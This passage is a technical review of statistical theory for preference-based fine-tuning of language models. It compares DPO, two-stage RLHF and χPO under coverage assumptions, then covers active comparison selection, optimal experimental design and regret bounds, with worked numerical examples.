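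The formal proof assumes, in DPO's favor, that the reward implied by the DPO policy matches the true reward on the reference model's responses, up to a mean squared error of ε. Even then, the policy can underestimate the rewards of both A and B by √ε, which leaves some probability for C. If Z is 1, that probability is 1 − exp(−√ε/α). With an error of only 0.1 in each reward and α = 0.1, C receives 63% of the probability.

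Because π_ref gives C zero probability, the KL penalty is then infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity. Real language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty would be finite, and the drop in true reward is bounded in any case. But the loss function would still do little to stop probability from moving to responses that nobody has compared.

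Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO. Its gap, measured on the penalised objective, is at most of order C√ε, where C now bounds the ratio π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) for every policy, prompt and response. If the policies include one that always gives a particular response, π_ref must give that response with probability at least 1/C. Suppose a response has 100 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and π_ref gives each a probability of one half. The whole response then has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. C would therefore be extremely large for language models, above 10³⁰ in this example.

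The two-stage procedure needs less coverage because it estimates the KL penalty on responses the current policy has just written. If the policy starts to produce C, the penalty applies immediately. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The final policy must do at least as well as π_ref on the penalised objective, and it can gain at most 2R in estimated reward, so its KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/α. The proof therefore needs coverage only of policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the probability ratios of such policies can still be exponentially large. They also note that the same counterexample would make the two-stage procedure fail if the reward model's scores were unbounded, although developers normally clip or rescale them.

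Song and colleagues call the two-stage procedure online because it generates new responses, but its human comparisons are fixed, as they are in DPO. The learner uses the new responses to detect where its policy has moved, so that the penalty can limit that movement.

Song and colleagues applied the same idea in HyPO, a hybrid method that adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled responses. They trained two language models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Results for general chat were less clear. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 before this training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the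 HyPO model did better than both the original model and the DPO model. The experiments support penalising the model on its own responses, but they do not measure how much of DPO's disadvantage comes from poor coverage.

Shared features can make DPO less fragile, as in the linear theory. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The feature difference between the first two is (½, −½), half the difference between the first and the third. A policy built on these features can therefore learn to prefer the third response without seeing it in the data. In doing so, it may lower the probability of both responses in a compared pair, which researchers have also observed when training language models with DPO.

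### A stronger penalty than KL

Zhu and colleagues saw their theory as a reason for the regularisation in InstructGPT, which keeps the policy close to the original model. But Song and colleagues later conjectured that a KL penalty is too weak to give a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) support this conjecture with a counterexample in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, and propose a stronger penalty.

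The new penalty is the χ²-divergence, which equals C(π) up to a constant shift and scale. It averages the ratio of the policy's probability to π_ref's, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under π_ref, the logarithm is only 6.9.

C(π) is also the right measure of uncertainty. Suppose the estimated reward differences have a mean squared error of ε on pairs from π_ref. If one response in each pair comes from π instead, the average error is at most of order √(C(π) × ε), again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C(π) thus has the same role as the squared V⁻¹-norm in the linear theory, and penalizing the policy for it is a form of pessimism.

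The resulting algorithm, χPO, replaces each log[π/π_ref] in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log[π/π_ref] and clips the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α, the learned policy is worse than any chosen policy π by at most order √(C(π) log(N/δ)/n), where N is the number of candidate policies. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The proof doesn't require linear features, but it assumes that the candidates include the best policy for the penalised objective.

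Their counterexample shows how much the penalties in DPO and χPO can differ. A safe response has reward 0.5, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n). One of them, unknown in advance, has reward 1, and the other has reward 0. The remaining probability goes to a response with reward 0. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and maximum likelihood may then swap their rewards. If it does, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, DPO gives the bad rare response about 96% of the probability. With the same reward estimate and α, χPO gives it about 0.5% and almost always chooses the safe response.

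In this example, a DPO user who happened to set α near 0.15 would lose only about 0.03 relative to the safe response. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no α works. In the simple example, the two-stage procedure with a KL penalty would also produce DPO's best policy, so sampling new responses would not avoid the problem.

χPO has its own tuning problem. Its best α depends on the coverage and the true reward of the policies one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose it from the data. A default value that needs no such knowledge gives a weaker bound, proportional to C(π) instead of its square root. They also prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough if people's preferences do not follow from a reward at all, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

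### Can a developer check coverage?

The bounds contain the features or probabilities of the best policy, which the developer doesn't know. But V depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer with fixed features can calculate the norm of f(π) − v for any candidate policy, such as the current product, a stronger model or a set of expert-written answers. If the norm is small, the pessimistic policy cannot be much worse than that candidate.

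The ellipsoid also gives an upper bound on the gap itself. If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the gap is at most the highest reward the ellipsoid allows for any policy minus L(π̂), the lowest reward it allows for the learned policy. This bound is small if the data cover every policy that could still be the best. Bad responses need less coverage if the data already rule them out.

When people have compared only A and B, the calculation correctly shows that C's reward is uncertain, but it cannot show whether this uncertainty leaves the pessimistic policy with a gap. If C's reward were −2 instead of 2, B would be the best response and there would be no gap. People would still give the same answers about A and B, so no analysis of the dataset can distinguish the two cases. The developer needs a comparison that involves C, or at least its second feature, and an active learner could ask for one.

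Applying this to language models is harder. The density ratios require the probabilities that the original models gave to their responses, and someone who downloads preferences on the output of 17 models usually doesn't have them. The feature-based calculation, like the theorems, holds only while φ is fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to non-linear rewards, but part of the error in that bound remains even with unlimited data. The radius β also depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify and on B, a bound on the size of the true weights that nobody can check directly. The norms are therefore more useful for finding poorly covered prompts and responses than for certifying a numerical gap.

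### Comparing whole trajectories

Coverage becomes more demanding when people compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's movements or a whole conversation. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) assume that people comparing two trajectories are more likely to prefer the one with the higher total reward.

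Their algorithm, FREEHAND, follows the same steps as the linear method but works with much more general reward functions. It fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and keeps every other candidate that explains the answers almost as well. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these candidates, after subtracting a baseline, the average reward of a reference set of trajectories. The baseline is needed because the answers depend only on differences in reward. Coverage is the largest factor by which a candidate's error can grow from the compared trajectories to a comparison of the target policy with the baseline. Zhan and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm can match any target policy for which this factor is small.

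Preference data can include every action the best policy would take and still not be enough to identify that policy. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and the assistant can be brief or detailed in each. The dataset contains only two kinds of conversation, brief then detailed and detailed then brief, and people prefer each kind half the time. They would answer this way if they liked detail equally in both turns, in which case the best policy is always detailed, but also if they disliked it equally in both turns, in which case the best policy is always brief. The comparisons therefore can't show which policy is better, even though each action appears in half the conversations at each turn. If people scored each turn separately, the same conversations would show which is better.

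Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that this difficulty is general. Learning from fixed comparisons of trajectories requires more coverage than learning from observed rewards at each step. FREEHAND's search over policies and reward functions is also computationally intractable in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still requires the data to cover whole trajectories, but it claims to give the first algorithm for this problem that is provably efficient in both data and computation.

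Long trajectories also tend to produce one-sided preferences. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and H, which keeps the probability of either answer above a fixed minimum. With H = 10, that minimum is about 1 in 22,000, so some comparisons would almost always produce the same answer.

Asking about individual actions reduces the coverage requirement. Zhan and colleagues also analyse this case, where the data only need to cover pairs of situations and actions. The guarantee depends on how much a single action can reduce the total reward, which may be far less than the range of total rewards. However, it needs an extra condition on how clearly the best action stands out from the others. People must also judge each action by what would follow if every later decision were the best possible, which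 is hard for someone reading one turn of a conversation.

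## Active collection by uncertainty

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can collect information about response C that a fixed dataset may lack. It uses V to find the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, then asks a person to compare that pair. Das and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the learner's sub-optimality gap shrinks like 1/√T after T questions without any coverage condition, even though its final policy is greedy.

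### A prompt that random sampling misses

Developers usually draw prompts at random from a large collection. Das and colleagues construct a case in which random sampling fails. Each of N prompts has a better and a worse response. The feature difference between the two is (1, 0) for all prompts but one, and (−½, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the better response scores α/2 higher at every prompt.

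If T is much smaller than N, a random sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. If people also prefer the better response every time, the maximum likelihood estimate among weights of norm at most α is (α, 0). This estimate is right about the ordinary prompts, but for the unusual prompt it scores the better response α/2 below the worse one. The greedy policy therefore picks the worse one and loses α/2. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), so people rarely prefer the worse response. With 10,001 prompts and 100 questions, the policy loses 9.2 with probability at least 98%.

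Random sampling fails only temporarily in this example, because after 3N questions it has a 95% chance of having drawn the unusual prompt at least once. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial when the budget exceeds the number of prompts. The result also depends on judging the policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,001 prompts, the loss is only 0.0009. The example therefore shows that random sampling can do badly when rare prompts need different information from the common ones, but not that it is generally poor.

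### Asking about the most uncertain pair

In each round, the active learner considers every prompt x and every two responses a and a′, and asks about the combination with the largest value of

‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖ under V⁻¹.

In the case above, suppose λ = 1 and the learner first asks about an ordinary prompt. The squared norm for the other ordinary prompts falls from 1 to 0.5, while for the unusual prompt it falls only to 0.875. The learner therefore asks about the unusual prompt next. If people prefer the better response both times, the maximum likelihood estimate equals the true θ*.

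In the running example, A, B and C have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the squared norms before each of the first five questions, again with λ = 1.

| Question | B and A | C and A | C and B | The learner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | C and B |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | B and A (tie) |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | C and A (tie) |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | C and B |
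| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Any pair (tie) |

The learner rotates among the three pairs, so it compares each pair n/3 times. Ignoring λ, V is then n/3 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the squared norm of every pair is 2/n. At n = 200 the uncertainty about C relative to A is 0.1, whereas in a dataset that compares only A and B it stays at 1 for every n.

The learner has to choose both responses in each comparison. Das and colleagues contrast their rule with an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues, which picked the second response at random. A random response will often be clearly worse than a carefully chosen one, so the result of the comparison is predictable and adds little information.

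### Why the gap shrinks

The proof starts from the earlier inequality for greedy policies, where u is the features of the best response to a prompt minus those of the chosen one. Let θ̂ₜ be the estimate before question t, and let the final policy be greedy with respect to θ̄, the average of all T estimates. Then u·θ̄ ≤ 0 at any prompt, and therefore

u·θ* ≤ u·(θ* − θ̄) = (1/T) Σ u·(θ* − θ̂ₜ) ≤ (β/T) Σ (‖u‖ under Vₜ⁻¹),

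where the last step applies the confidence ellipsoid in every round.

The learner could not have known u in advance, because it depends on the best response and on the final policy. But u is a difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the learner could have asked about that pair in every round. It asked about zₜ instead because zₜ had the largest norm. Each norm of u is therefore at most the corresponding norm of zₜ, and

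gap ≤ (β/T) Σ (‖zₜ‖ under Vₜ⁻¹).

The right-hand side contains only the questions the learner actually asked. It remains to show that their norms cannot all stay large. Adding a comparison z to V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + s, where s is the squared norm of z under V⁻¹. The logarithm of the determinant therefore grows by log(1 + s) with each question. The determinant cannot grow very fast, because feature differences have length at most 2L. After T questions, the logarithm has grown by at most d log(1 + 4TL²/(λd)). If every s is at most 1, then s ≤ 2 log(1 + s), which gives

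Σ (‖zₜ‖ under Vₜ⁻¹)² ≤ 2d log(1 + 4TL²/(λd)).

This result is called the elliptic potential lemma. If λ is at least 4L², every s is at most 1. With a smaller λ, s can exceed 1 for a few early questions, but too few to change the rate. In the running example, the squared norms of the first 199 questions add up to about 11, and asking ten times as many would add only about 4.6.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T norms is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

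gap ≤ β √(2d log(1 + 4TL²/(λd)) / T).

With a radius β of order √(κd), the gap is Õ(d√(κ/T)). One factor of √d comes from the radius, and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore. The bound holds at every prompt, so it covers both the worst-case gap that Das and colleagues use and the average gap that Li and colleagues use. Li and colleagues prove the same rate with their one-pass estimator.

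In their theoretical rules, both groups replace V with a matrix that weights each past comparison by the slope of the logistic function. This lets them prove a factor of √κ instead of κ. Das and colleagues average the estimates because their weights change with every new estimate, so the largest norm can rise as comparisons accumulate. With V alone, the largest norm could only fall, so the last estimate would satisfy the same bound.

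The guarantee does not prove that active collection beats random sampling in the case with the unusual prompt. The norm bound there allows reward differences of up to 18.4, so κ is about 10⁸. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 9.2 only after more than four million questions. By then, random sampling would almost certainly have drawn the unusual prompt hundreds of times. The direct calculation, which shows that two questions are enough, is better evidence for the rule than the general theorem.

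### Planning every question in advance

V does not depend on the answers, so a learner that uses it to choose questions could choose all T of them before anyone answers the first. The practical version that Das and colleagues use in their experiments collects answers in batches, but the answers never affect which pairs it selects.

Planning all the questions at once is a classical problem in statistics, called optimal experimental design. Suppose a planner gives each feature difference z a share π(z) of the questions, and let M be the sum of π(z)zzᵀ. The planner wants to minimise the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z, the squared norm of z under M⁻¹. This largest value is at least d, because the π-weighted average of zᵀM⁻¹z is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that some allocation achieves exactly d, and that the same allocation maximises the determinant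 of M. The uncertainty rule is a step-by-step version of this, since in each round it picks the question that most increases the determinant of V. In the running example d is 2, and the even split achieves it.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a collection of prompts with several responses each. Scheid and colleagues compute a nearly optimal allocation with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard numerical method. People then compare each pair about Tπ(z) times, and the learner fits the reward model once. The squared norm of every pair in the collection is at most about d/T, so a greedy policy loses at most about β√(d/T), the same rate as the sequential learner. The paper gives this rate as Õ(d/√T) because it assumes features and weights have norm at most 1, which keeps κ below 10.

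The learner receives a fixed dataset, so a passive dataset with an optimal design gives the same guarantee as active collection and does not require pessimism. Choosing the questions removes the coverage condition but does not improve the worst-case rate.

Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap of order d/√T, for at least 16 features and at least d² questions. Apart from logarithms, their upper bound depends on d and T in the same way, but its constant is 30, while the lower bound's is about 0.0017. This difference, a factor of almost 18,000, leaves the actual size of the gap very uncertain. The condition on T is also demanding, since d² is almost 17 million with the 4,096 features that Li and colleagues use.

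How much a developer gains from planning depends on how evenly random sampling would divide the comparisons. If it would divide them evenly, planning gains nothing. Suppose instead that 99% of random comparisons are between A and B, and 1% are between A and C. The squared norm for C and A is then 100/n, compared with 2/n for an even split, so random sampling needs 50 times as many comparisons to reach the same certainty about that pair.

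A passive dataset can be better than an optimal design. If people compared only B and C, the squared norm of that pair would be 1/n, half its value under the even split. In d dimensions the advantage can be a factor of d. But whoever collected the data would need to know that A was not worth asking about. An optimal design covers every direction because it has to work for any θ*.

### Using the answers to choose the next question

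Once some answers are available, the learner can also avoid questions whose answers it can predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose comparisons with the Fisher information matrix,

Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ,

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The weight p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer and also the slope of the logistic function. It is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 when one response wins 73% of the time, 0.10 at 88% and 0.01 at 99%. The learner does not know p, so Shen and colleagues use the current model's prediction. They then select the batch that makes the determinant as large as possible.

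In the running example, C beats A 88% of the time, while the other two pairs are closer. The allocation that maximises the determinant of the Fisher matrix gives 47% of the questions to B and A, 47% to C and B, and only 6% to C and A. The learner can infer the reward difference between C and A from the other two comparisons. An even split needs only about 4.5% more questions to reach the same determinant. Weighting the questions this way helps much more when many comparisons in the collection have nearly certain answers.

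According to Shen and colleagues, a 2024 method by Mukherjee and colleagues for a different kind of preference data maximises the determinant without the Fisher weights. That method needs no preliminary reward model, so a poor early model cannot distort its choices. The Fisher weights depend on the current model's predictions. If that model wrongly predicts that one response almost always wins, the learner will avoid the question that could correct it.

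Finding the best batch exactly is usually intractable because there are so many possible batches. Shen and colleagues instead start from the whole collection, calculate how much the determinant would change if each comparison in turn were given slightly less weight, and keep the comparisons with the largest effect. For a pair z, this effect is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared norm of z under the inverse of the whole collection's matrix. The first factor is the variance of the answer, and the second is the quantity used in the uncertainty rule.

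Two simpler rules leave out part of this score. The first picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It can select two nearly identical responses, whose feature difference is close to zero, so comparing them provides almost no information. The second picks the pair with the largest difference in estimated reward, but the answer for that pair is often the easiest to predict.

Li and colleagues use a version of the second rule when they apply their active method to language models. The model samples several responses to a prompt, and the learner selects the ones with the highest and lowest estimated rewards for comparison. They regard this as a way to find responses with very different features with little computation. But it measures feature differences only in the direction of the current weight estimate. Suppose the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.5. The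 learner selects B and A, and the answers improve its estimate of the first weight while the estimate for C stays at 0.5. It may therefore never select C, which is the best response. The theorem does not cover this version of the rule. With many prompts, other comparisons might reveal the second weight, but the rule does not ensure it.

### Spending more questions on near-ties

Some pairs are much easier to order than others, which the worst-case rate does not reflect. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, exploit this difference for a collection of prompts with two responses each. They want the reward model to identify the better response in every pair with as few questions as possible.

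Suppose the learner estimates one reward difference as 1.5 ± 1 and another as 0.1 ± 0.4. The uncertainty rule selects the first pair because its interval is wider. But that whole interval lies above zero, so it is already clear which response is better. Only the second pair is still undecided, because its interval includes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval, and select the pair with the highest score. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.3, so they select the second.

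They prove that the new rule can save many questions. In their example, d pairs each depend on a separate weight, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Determining the order of the last pair takes about 1/ε² questions, while each of the others takes only a fixed number. The uncertainty rule treats all pairs alike, so it needs Õ(d/ε²) questions, whereas the new rule needs Õ(d + 1/ε²). With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

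The saving applies to a different goal from reducing the sub-optimality gap. Choosing the wrong response in the last pair loses only ε in reward, so a learner that accepts a gap of 0.1 could leave that pair unresolved and stop after about d questions. Zhao and Jun argue that the order of all pairs matters, because a reward model that identifies the best of three responses may still rank the other two in the wrong order. But someone who cares only about the final policy's reward should not use most of the question budget on pairs that hardly affect it. Annotators' mistakes are also most likely to matter on near-ties.

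Zhao and Jun prove a more general result for a second algorithm, which repeatedly computes an optimal design for the pairs it has not yet resolved. The main term in its number of questions depends on how close the actual pairs are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is within a factor of about 1.2 of a lower bound if reward differences are at most 2, and within a factor of about 19 if they are at most 5. However, the algorithm first needs a warm-up in which the number of questions grows like d². Its final confidence bound also requires questions chosen independently of the answers, so people have to compare all the pairs from the main phase again at the end.

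A learner judged by the sub-optimality gap can stop collecting comparisons on responses already shown to be worse. Das and colleagues do this in a version of their method for general preference models. It removes a response once another clearly beats it, and removes a prompt once only one response is left. Their proof still gives only a worst-case rate, which for linear rewards is κd/√T, worse than their main result by a factor of √κ.

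### When the learner cannot ask about everything

The central step of the proof compares the learner's question with the pair (best response, chosen response), which works only if the learner could have asked about that pair. Scheid and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. The first T − 1 prompts all offer the same two responses, which differ only in one feature, and the last prompt offers two responses that differ only in another. The learner gets at most one answer about the second feature, so its worst-case gap stays above a fixed constant for every T. Real prompts do not arrive in such an adversarial order, but a system can face the same problem when users start asking about a new subject.

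A fixed pool of responses limits the learner in a similar way. In their experiments, Das and colleagues select from existing pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to train a model that can write new ones. A bound on the norm of every feature difference in the pool also gives a bound for combinations of those differences. For example, if the pool pairs A with B and B with C, the difference between C and A is the sum of the differences between C and B and between B and A, so by the triangle inequality its norm is at most twice the largest norm in the pool. The guarantee does not apply to a new response if no combination of pool pairs gives the feature difference between it and an existing response.

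Without a fixed pool, the learner would have to search every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The proof does not need the exact maximum, though. If every question's norm is at least half the largest possible, the bound only doubles. Sampling 16 responses to a prompt gives the learner 120 pairs to choose from, but it cannot check whether the best pair comes close to the maximum over all texts. If the model almost never writes C, C may not appear in any of the sampled pairs.

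Even an exact search might select nonsense that no sensible policy would ever produce, because such responses can have the most unusual features. The proof guarantees accuracy for every response the learner can ask about, so the learner must explore those feature directions anyway. A developer could restrict the search to plausible responses, but the guarantee would then cover only policies that choose among them.

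As in the passive case, the features must also stay fixed. A developer who retrains the whole reward model after each batch can recompute V with the new features, but the confidence ellipsoid relies on the true reward being linear in the same features throughout, which retraining does not ensure. In the main experiment of Das and colleagues, the features come from a GPT-2 model that they had already trained on film reviews. The feature map is therefore fixed, but the true reward may not be linear in those features.

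### Gathering trajectories before asking for labels

When people compare whole trajectories, the learner usually cannot pick the most informative pair directly. It has to produce the trajectories by acting, and it may not know which actions lead to which situations. However, producing a trajectory in a simulator can take little effort, while a human comparison takes much more.

In separate 2023 work, Zhan and colleagues proposed reward-agnostic exploration for this situation. The learner gathers trajectories first and asks for preference labels later. As with optimal design, the learner doesn't need to know anything about the reward to look for trajectories that would make V informative.

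In the earlier two-turn example, every conversation had one brief and one detailed turn, so the answers could not show whether people liked detail. A learner that explores first would also produce a conversation with two brief turns and one with two detailed turns. Comparing these two shows which style people prefer. The learner could later reuse the same trajectories for a second group of people with different preferences, who would only need to provide new labels.

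A learner that collects trajectories before asking for preferences has no reward estimate, so it cannot calculate Fisher weights. When preferences are one-sided, it may therefore gather pairs that look informative but always receive the same answer. It can still use early labels to choose which stored trajectories to compare next. If two trajectories are so different that everyone prefers the same one, it can look for a closer match among the others it has stored.

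## Deployment-time collection and regret

When users supply the prompts, each comparison also has to help the person who asked. If response C would have been better than both A and B, a user shown only A and B is worse off, even if their choice improves the model. An active learner can ignore this loss, but a deployed learner has to find pairs that are both good and informative. Li and colleagues prove that the deployed learner's regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per user shrinks over time.

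### Counting one response or both

The regret defined earlier averages the losses of the two responses in each round. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which studies the same problem with neural networks as reward models, calls this average regret. It contrasts it with weak regret, which counts only the better response. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the two measures give very different scores:

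| Responses shown | Average regret | Weak regret | What the answer helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1 | First weight |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | Second weight |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | Difference between the weights |
| C twice | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The active rule splits its questions evenly over the three pairs, so its total regret over 200 rounds is about 67 × (1.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 200. Showing C twice in every round would incur no regret, but the learner would have to know already that C is best. Under weak regret the problem almost disappears, because a learner could show A and C forever without incurring any.

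*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* measures regret using only the response that the learner lists first. A learner that always lists C first and picks the second response at random has no regret under this measure, but its average regret rises by 0.5 per round. The formula counts the first response whether or not the user chooses it, although the paper's justification is that users will choose the response they like better, so only that one matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who sees A and C picks A 12% of the time, so the chosen response has an average loss of 0.24. If users have to read both responses, the average of the two losses is the more sensible measure.

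*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) measures regret in preferences instead of rewards. For each round, it averages how often people would prefer the best option to each of the two shown, and subtracts the 50% expected if all were equally good. It then sums the results over rounds. A round with A and B adds (0.88 + 0.73 − 1)/2, or about 0.31. If the norms of the features and weights are at most 1, this measure lies between about 1/7.4 and 1/2 of the average regret, so a learner that does well on one does well on the other. With larger rewards the two can diverge, because preference regret never exceeds 0.5 per round and so barely distinguishes a response that loses 5 units from one that loses 50.

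### A best guess and a plausible rival

Li and colleagues choose the two responses by different rules. The first response, aₜ, is the greedy choice, the one with the highest estimated reward φ(xₜ, a)·θ̂ₜ. The second, a′ₜ, maximises

φ(xₜ, a′)·θ̂ₜ + β × (‖φ(xₜ, a′) − φ(xₜ, aₜ)‖ under Vₜ⁻¹).

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, so the learner favours a response whose reward could still be high. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that a fixed dataset requires. The bonus measures uncertainty relative to the first response because the user's answer depends only on the difference between the two. After each answer, the learner updates θ̂ with the one-pass method.

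Suppose earlier users have compared B with A 99 times, λ = 1, and the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. Take β = 10 for illustration. The first response is B. As candidates for the second, A and B each score 1, while C scores 10.05 because nobody has compared it with anything. The learner therefore shows B and C, which adds 0.5 to the regret and collects the kind of comparison whose absence made the greedy policy fail on fixed data.

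As the estimates approach 0, 1 and 2, C becomes the first response. B appears beside it only while B's bonus exceeds the 1 unit of reward that B is expected to lose. This lasts for about 100 comparisons of B and C, which add about 50 to the total regret. After that, the learner mostly shows C twice, though B occasionally reappears because the radius β grows slowly with the number of rounds.

The rule has the same search problem as active collection when applied to a language model, since nobody can score every possible text. In practice, Li and colleagues sample several responses from the current model, show the one with the highest estimated reward, and take the other from the top 1/q of the estimates, where the developer chooses q. This keeps the second response reasonably good but leaves out the uncertainty bonus, so C in the example, which starts with a low estimate, might never get into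 the top group. The theorem covers only the original rule.

### Why regret grows like √T

The proof shows that a pair of responses can cost much only if comparing them is also informative. Let s be the norm of the feature difference zₜ under Vₜ⁻¹, and write r̂ for the estimated reward. If the confidence ellipsoid contains θ*, its error bound gives, for the best response a* and the first response a,

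r(a*) − r(a) ≤ r̂(a*) + β × (‖φ(a*) − φ(a)‖ under Vₜ⁻¹) − r̂(a).

The first two terms on the right are the score that a* would have received as the second response. The learner chose a′ because its score was at least as high, so

r(a*) − r(a) ≤ r̂(a′) − r̂(a) + βs.

Since a has the highest estimated reward, the first response loses at most βs. The second response's loss is the first's plus r(a) − r(a′), which is at most r̂(a) − r̂(a′) + βs. The estimated rewards cancel, so the second response loses at most 2βs.

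The average loss in the round is therefore at most 1.5βs. Li and colleagues get the same factor, although their written proof uses a bonus of 2β where their algorithm uses β. When the learner shows the same response twice, s is zero, so by this bound that response must be the best one.

The elliptic potential lemma from the previous section limits how large the norms can be in total. Summing over T rounds gives

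regret ≤ 1.5β √(2dT log(1 + 4TL²/(λd))),

which is Õ(d√(κT)) for a radius of order √(κd). Divided by T, this is 1.5 times the bound on the gap in active collection. The same lemma limits both, but an active learner's norms have to be at least as large as the norm for any pair that matters later. The norms of a deployed learner may be much smaller, but each one limits what the user could have lost in that round.

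The √T growth is unavoidable in general. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that chooses among K items in each round, and prove that no method can guarantee regret below order √(dT). Their two algorithms have regret of order d√T and √(dT log K). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, a 2021 paper by Saha alone also gives a near-optimal guarantee for K responses.

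The bound with log K is much better when there are few responses per prompt. With 4,096 features and 16 responses, d is about 38 times as large as √(d log K). If the possible responses are all texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the ratio falls to about 2. These ratios leave out constants and κ.

### Regret over whole trajectories

People may only be able to judge a conversation once it has ended. In the setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner picks two policies in each round, runs both, and asks a person which of the two trajectories is better. Regret depends on the average of the two policies' expected scores.

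The score can depend on the trajectory as a whole, not just on a sum of per-step rewards. For example, a user might welcome one clarifying question but resent a third. The best policy then has to take into account what it has already asked, and there are an enormous number of such history-dependent policies. The proof works because only policies that are optimal for some score of the assumed form can be the best policy, and there are far fewer of these.

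If the learner knows how its actions change the situation, the regret bound is Õ(SHd√T), where S is the number of possible situations and H is the length of a trajectory. If it has to learn this, the bound becomes Õ((√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)), where A is the number of actions. The notation in both bounds leaves out κ, which appears in the confidence set. Li and colleagues quote the result as Õ(dκ√T) and improve the factor κ to √κ, but their theorem covers only single responses.

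The factor S limits how useful these bounds are for language models. If every partial text counts as a separate situation, S exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰ after 100 tokens. The theorem is informative only for problems with few situations, such as a small simulated environment or a conversation whose partial texts have been grouped into a manageable number of types.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, avoid the dependence on S by asking an expert to compare individual actions. The expert prefers the action that would turn out better if the expert made all the later decisions. This is easier to judge than how each action would turn out under the best possible continuation, which the offline method of Zhan and colleagues requires. However, regret is measured against the expert's own policy, which is a weaker benchmark.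 The learner can still surpass the expert, since someone who chooses badly may recognise a better action when offered one. The regret bound then decreases by the value of such improvements.

### Turning low regret into a final policy

A company may want to stop learning at some point and keep a fixed policy. If prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a learner with low regret can be turned into a fixed policy with a small average gap. In each round, the learner has two rules, one for the first response and one for the second, and each can respond to any prompt. The company picks one of the T rounds at random, then one of that round's two rules, and keeps that rule as its final policy.

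Both rules depend only on earlier rounds, and the new prompt is independent of those rounds. The expected loss on the new prompt is therefore the average of the two rules' gaps. Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap of the stored rules ≤ regret/T + R√(log(1/δ)/(2T)),

where no response loses more than R. The last term allows for luck in which prompts happened to arrive, and comes from a standard inequality for sums of this type, due to Azuma and Hoeffding. Suppose regret is 500 after 10,000 rounds and R = 2. With δ = 0.05, the randomly chosen policy then has an expected gap of at most 0.05 + 0.024, or about 0.074.

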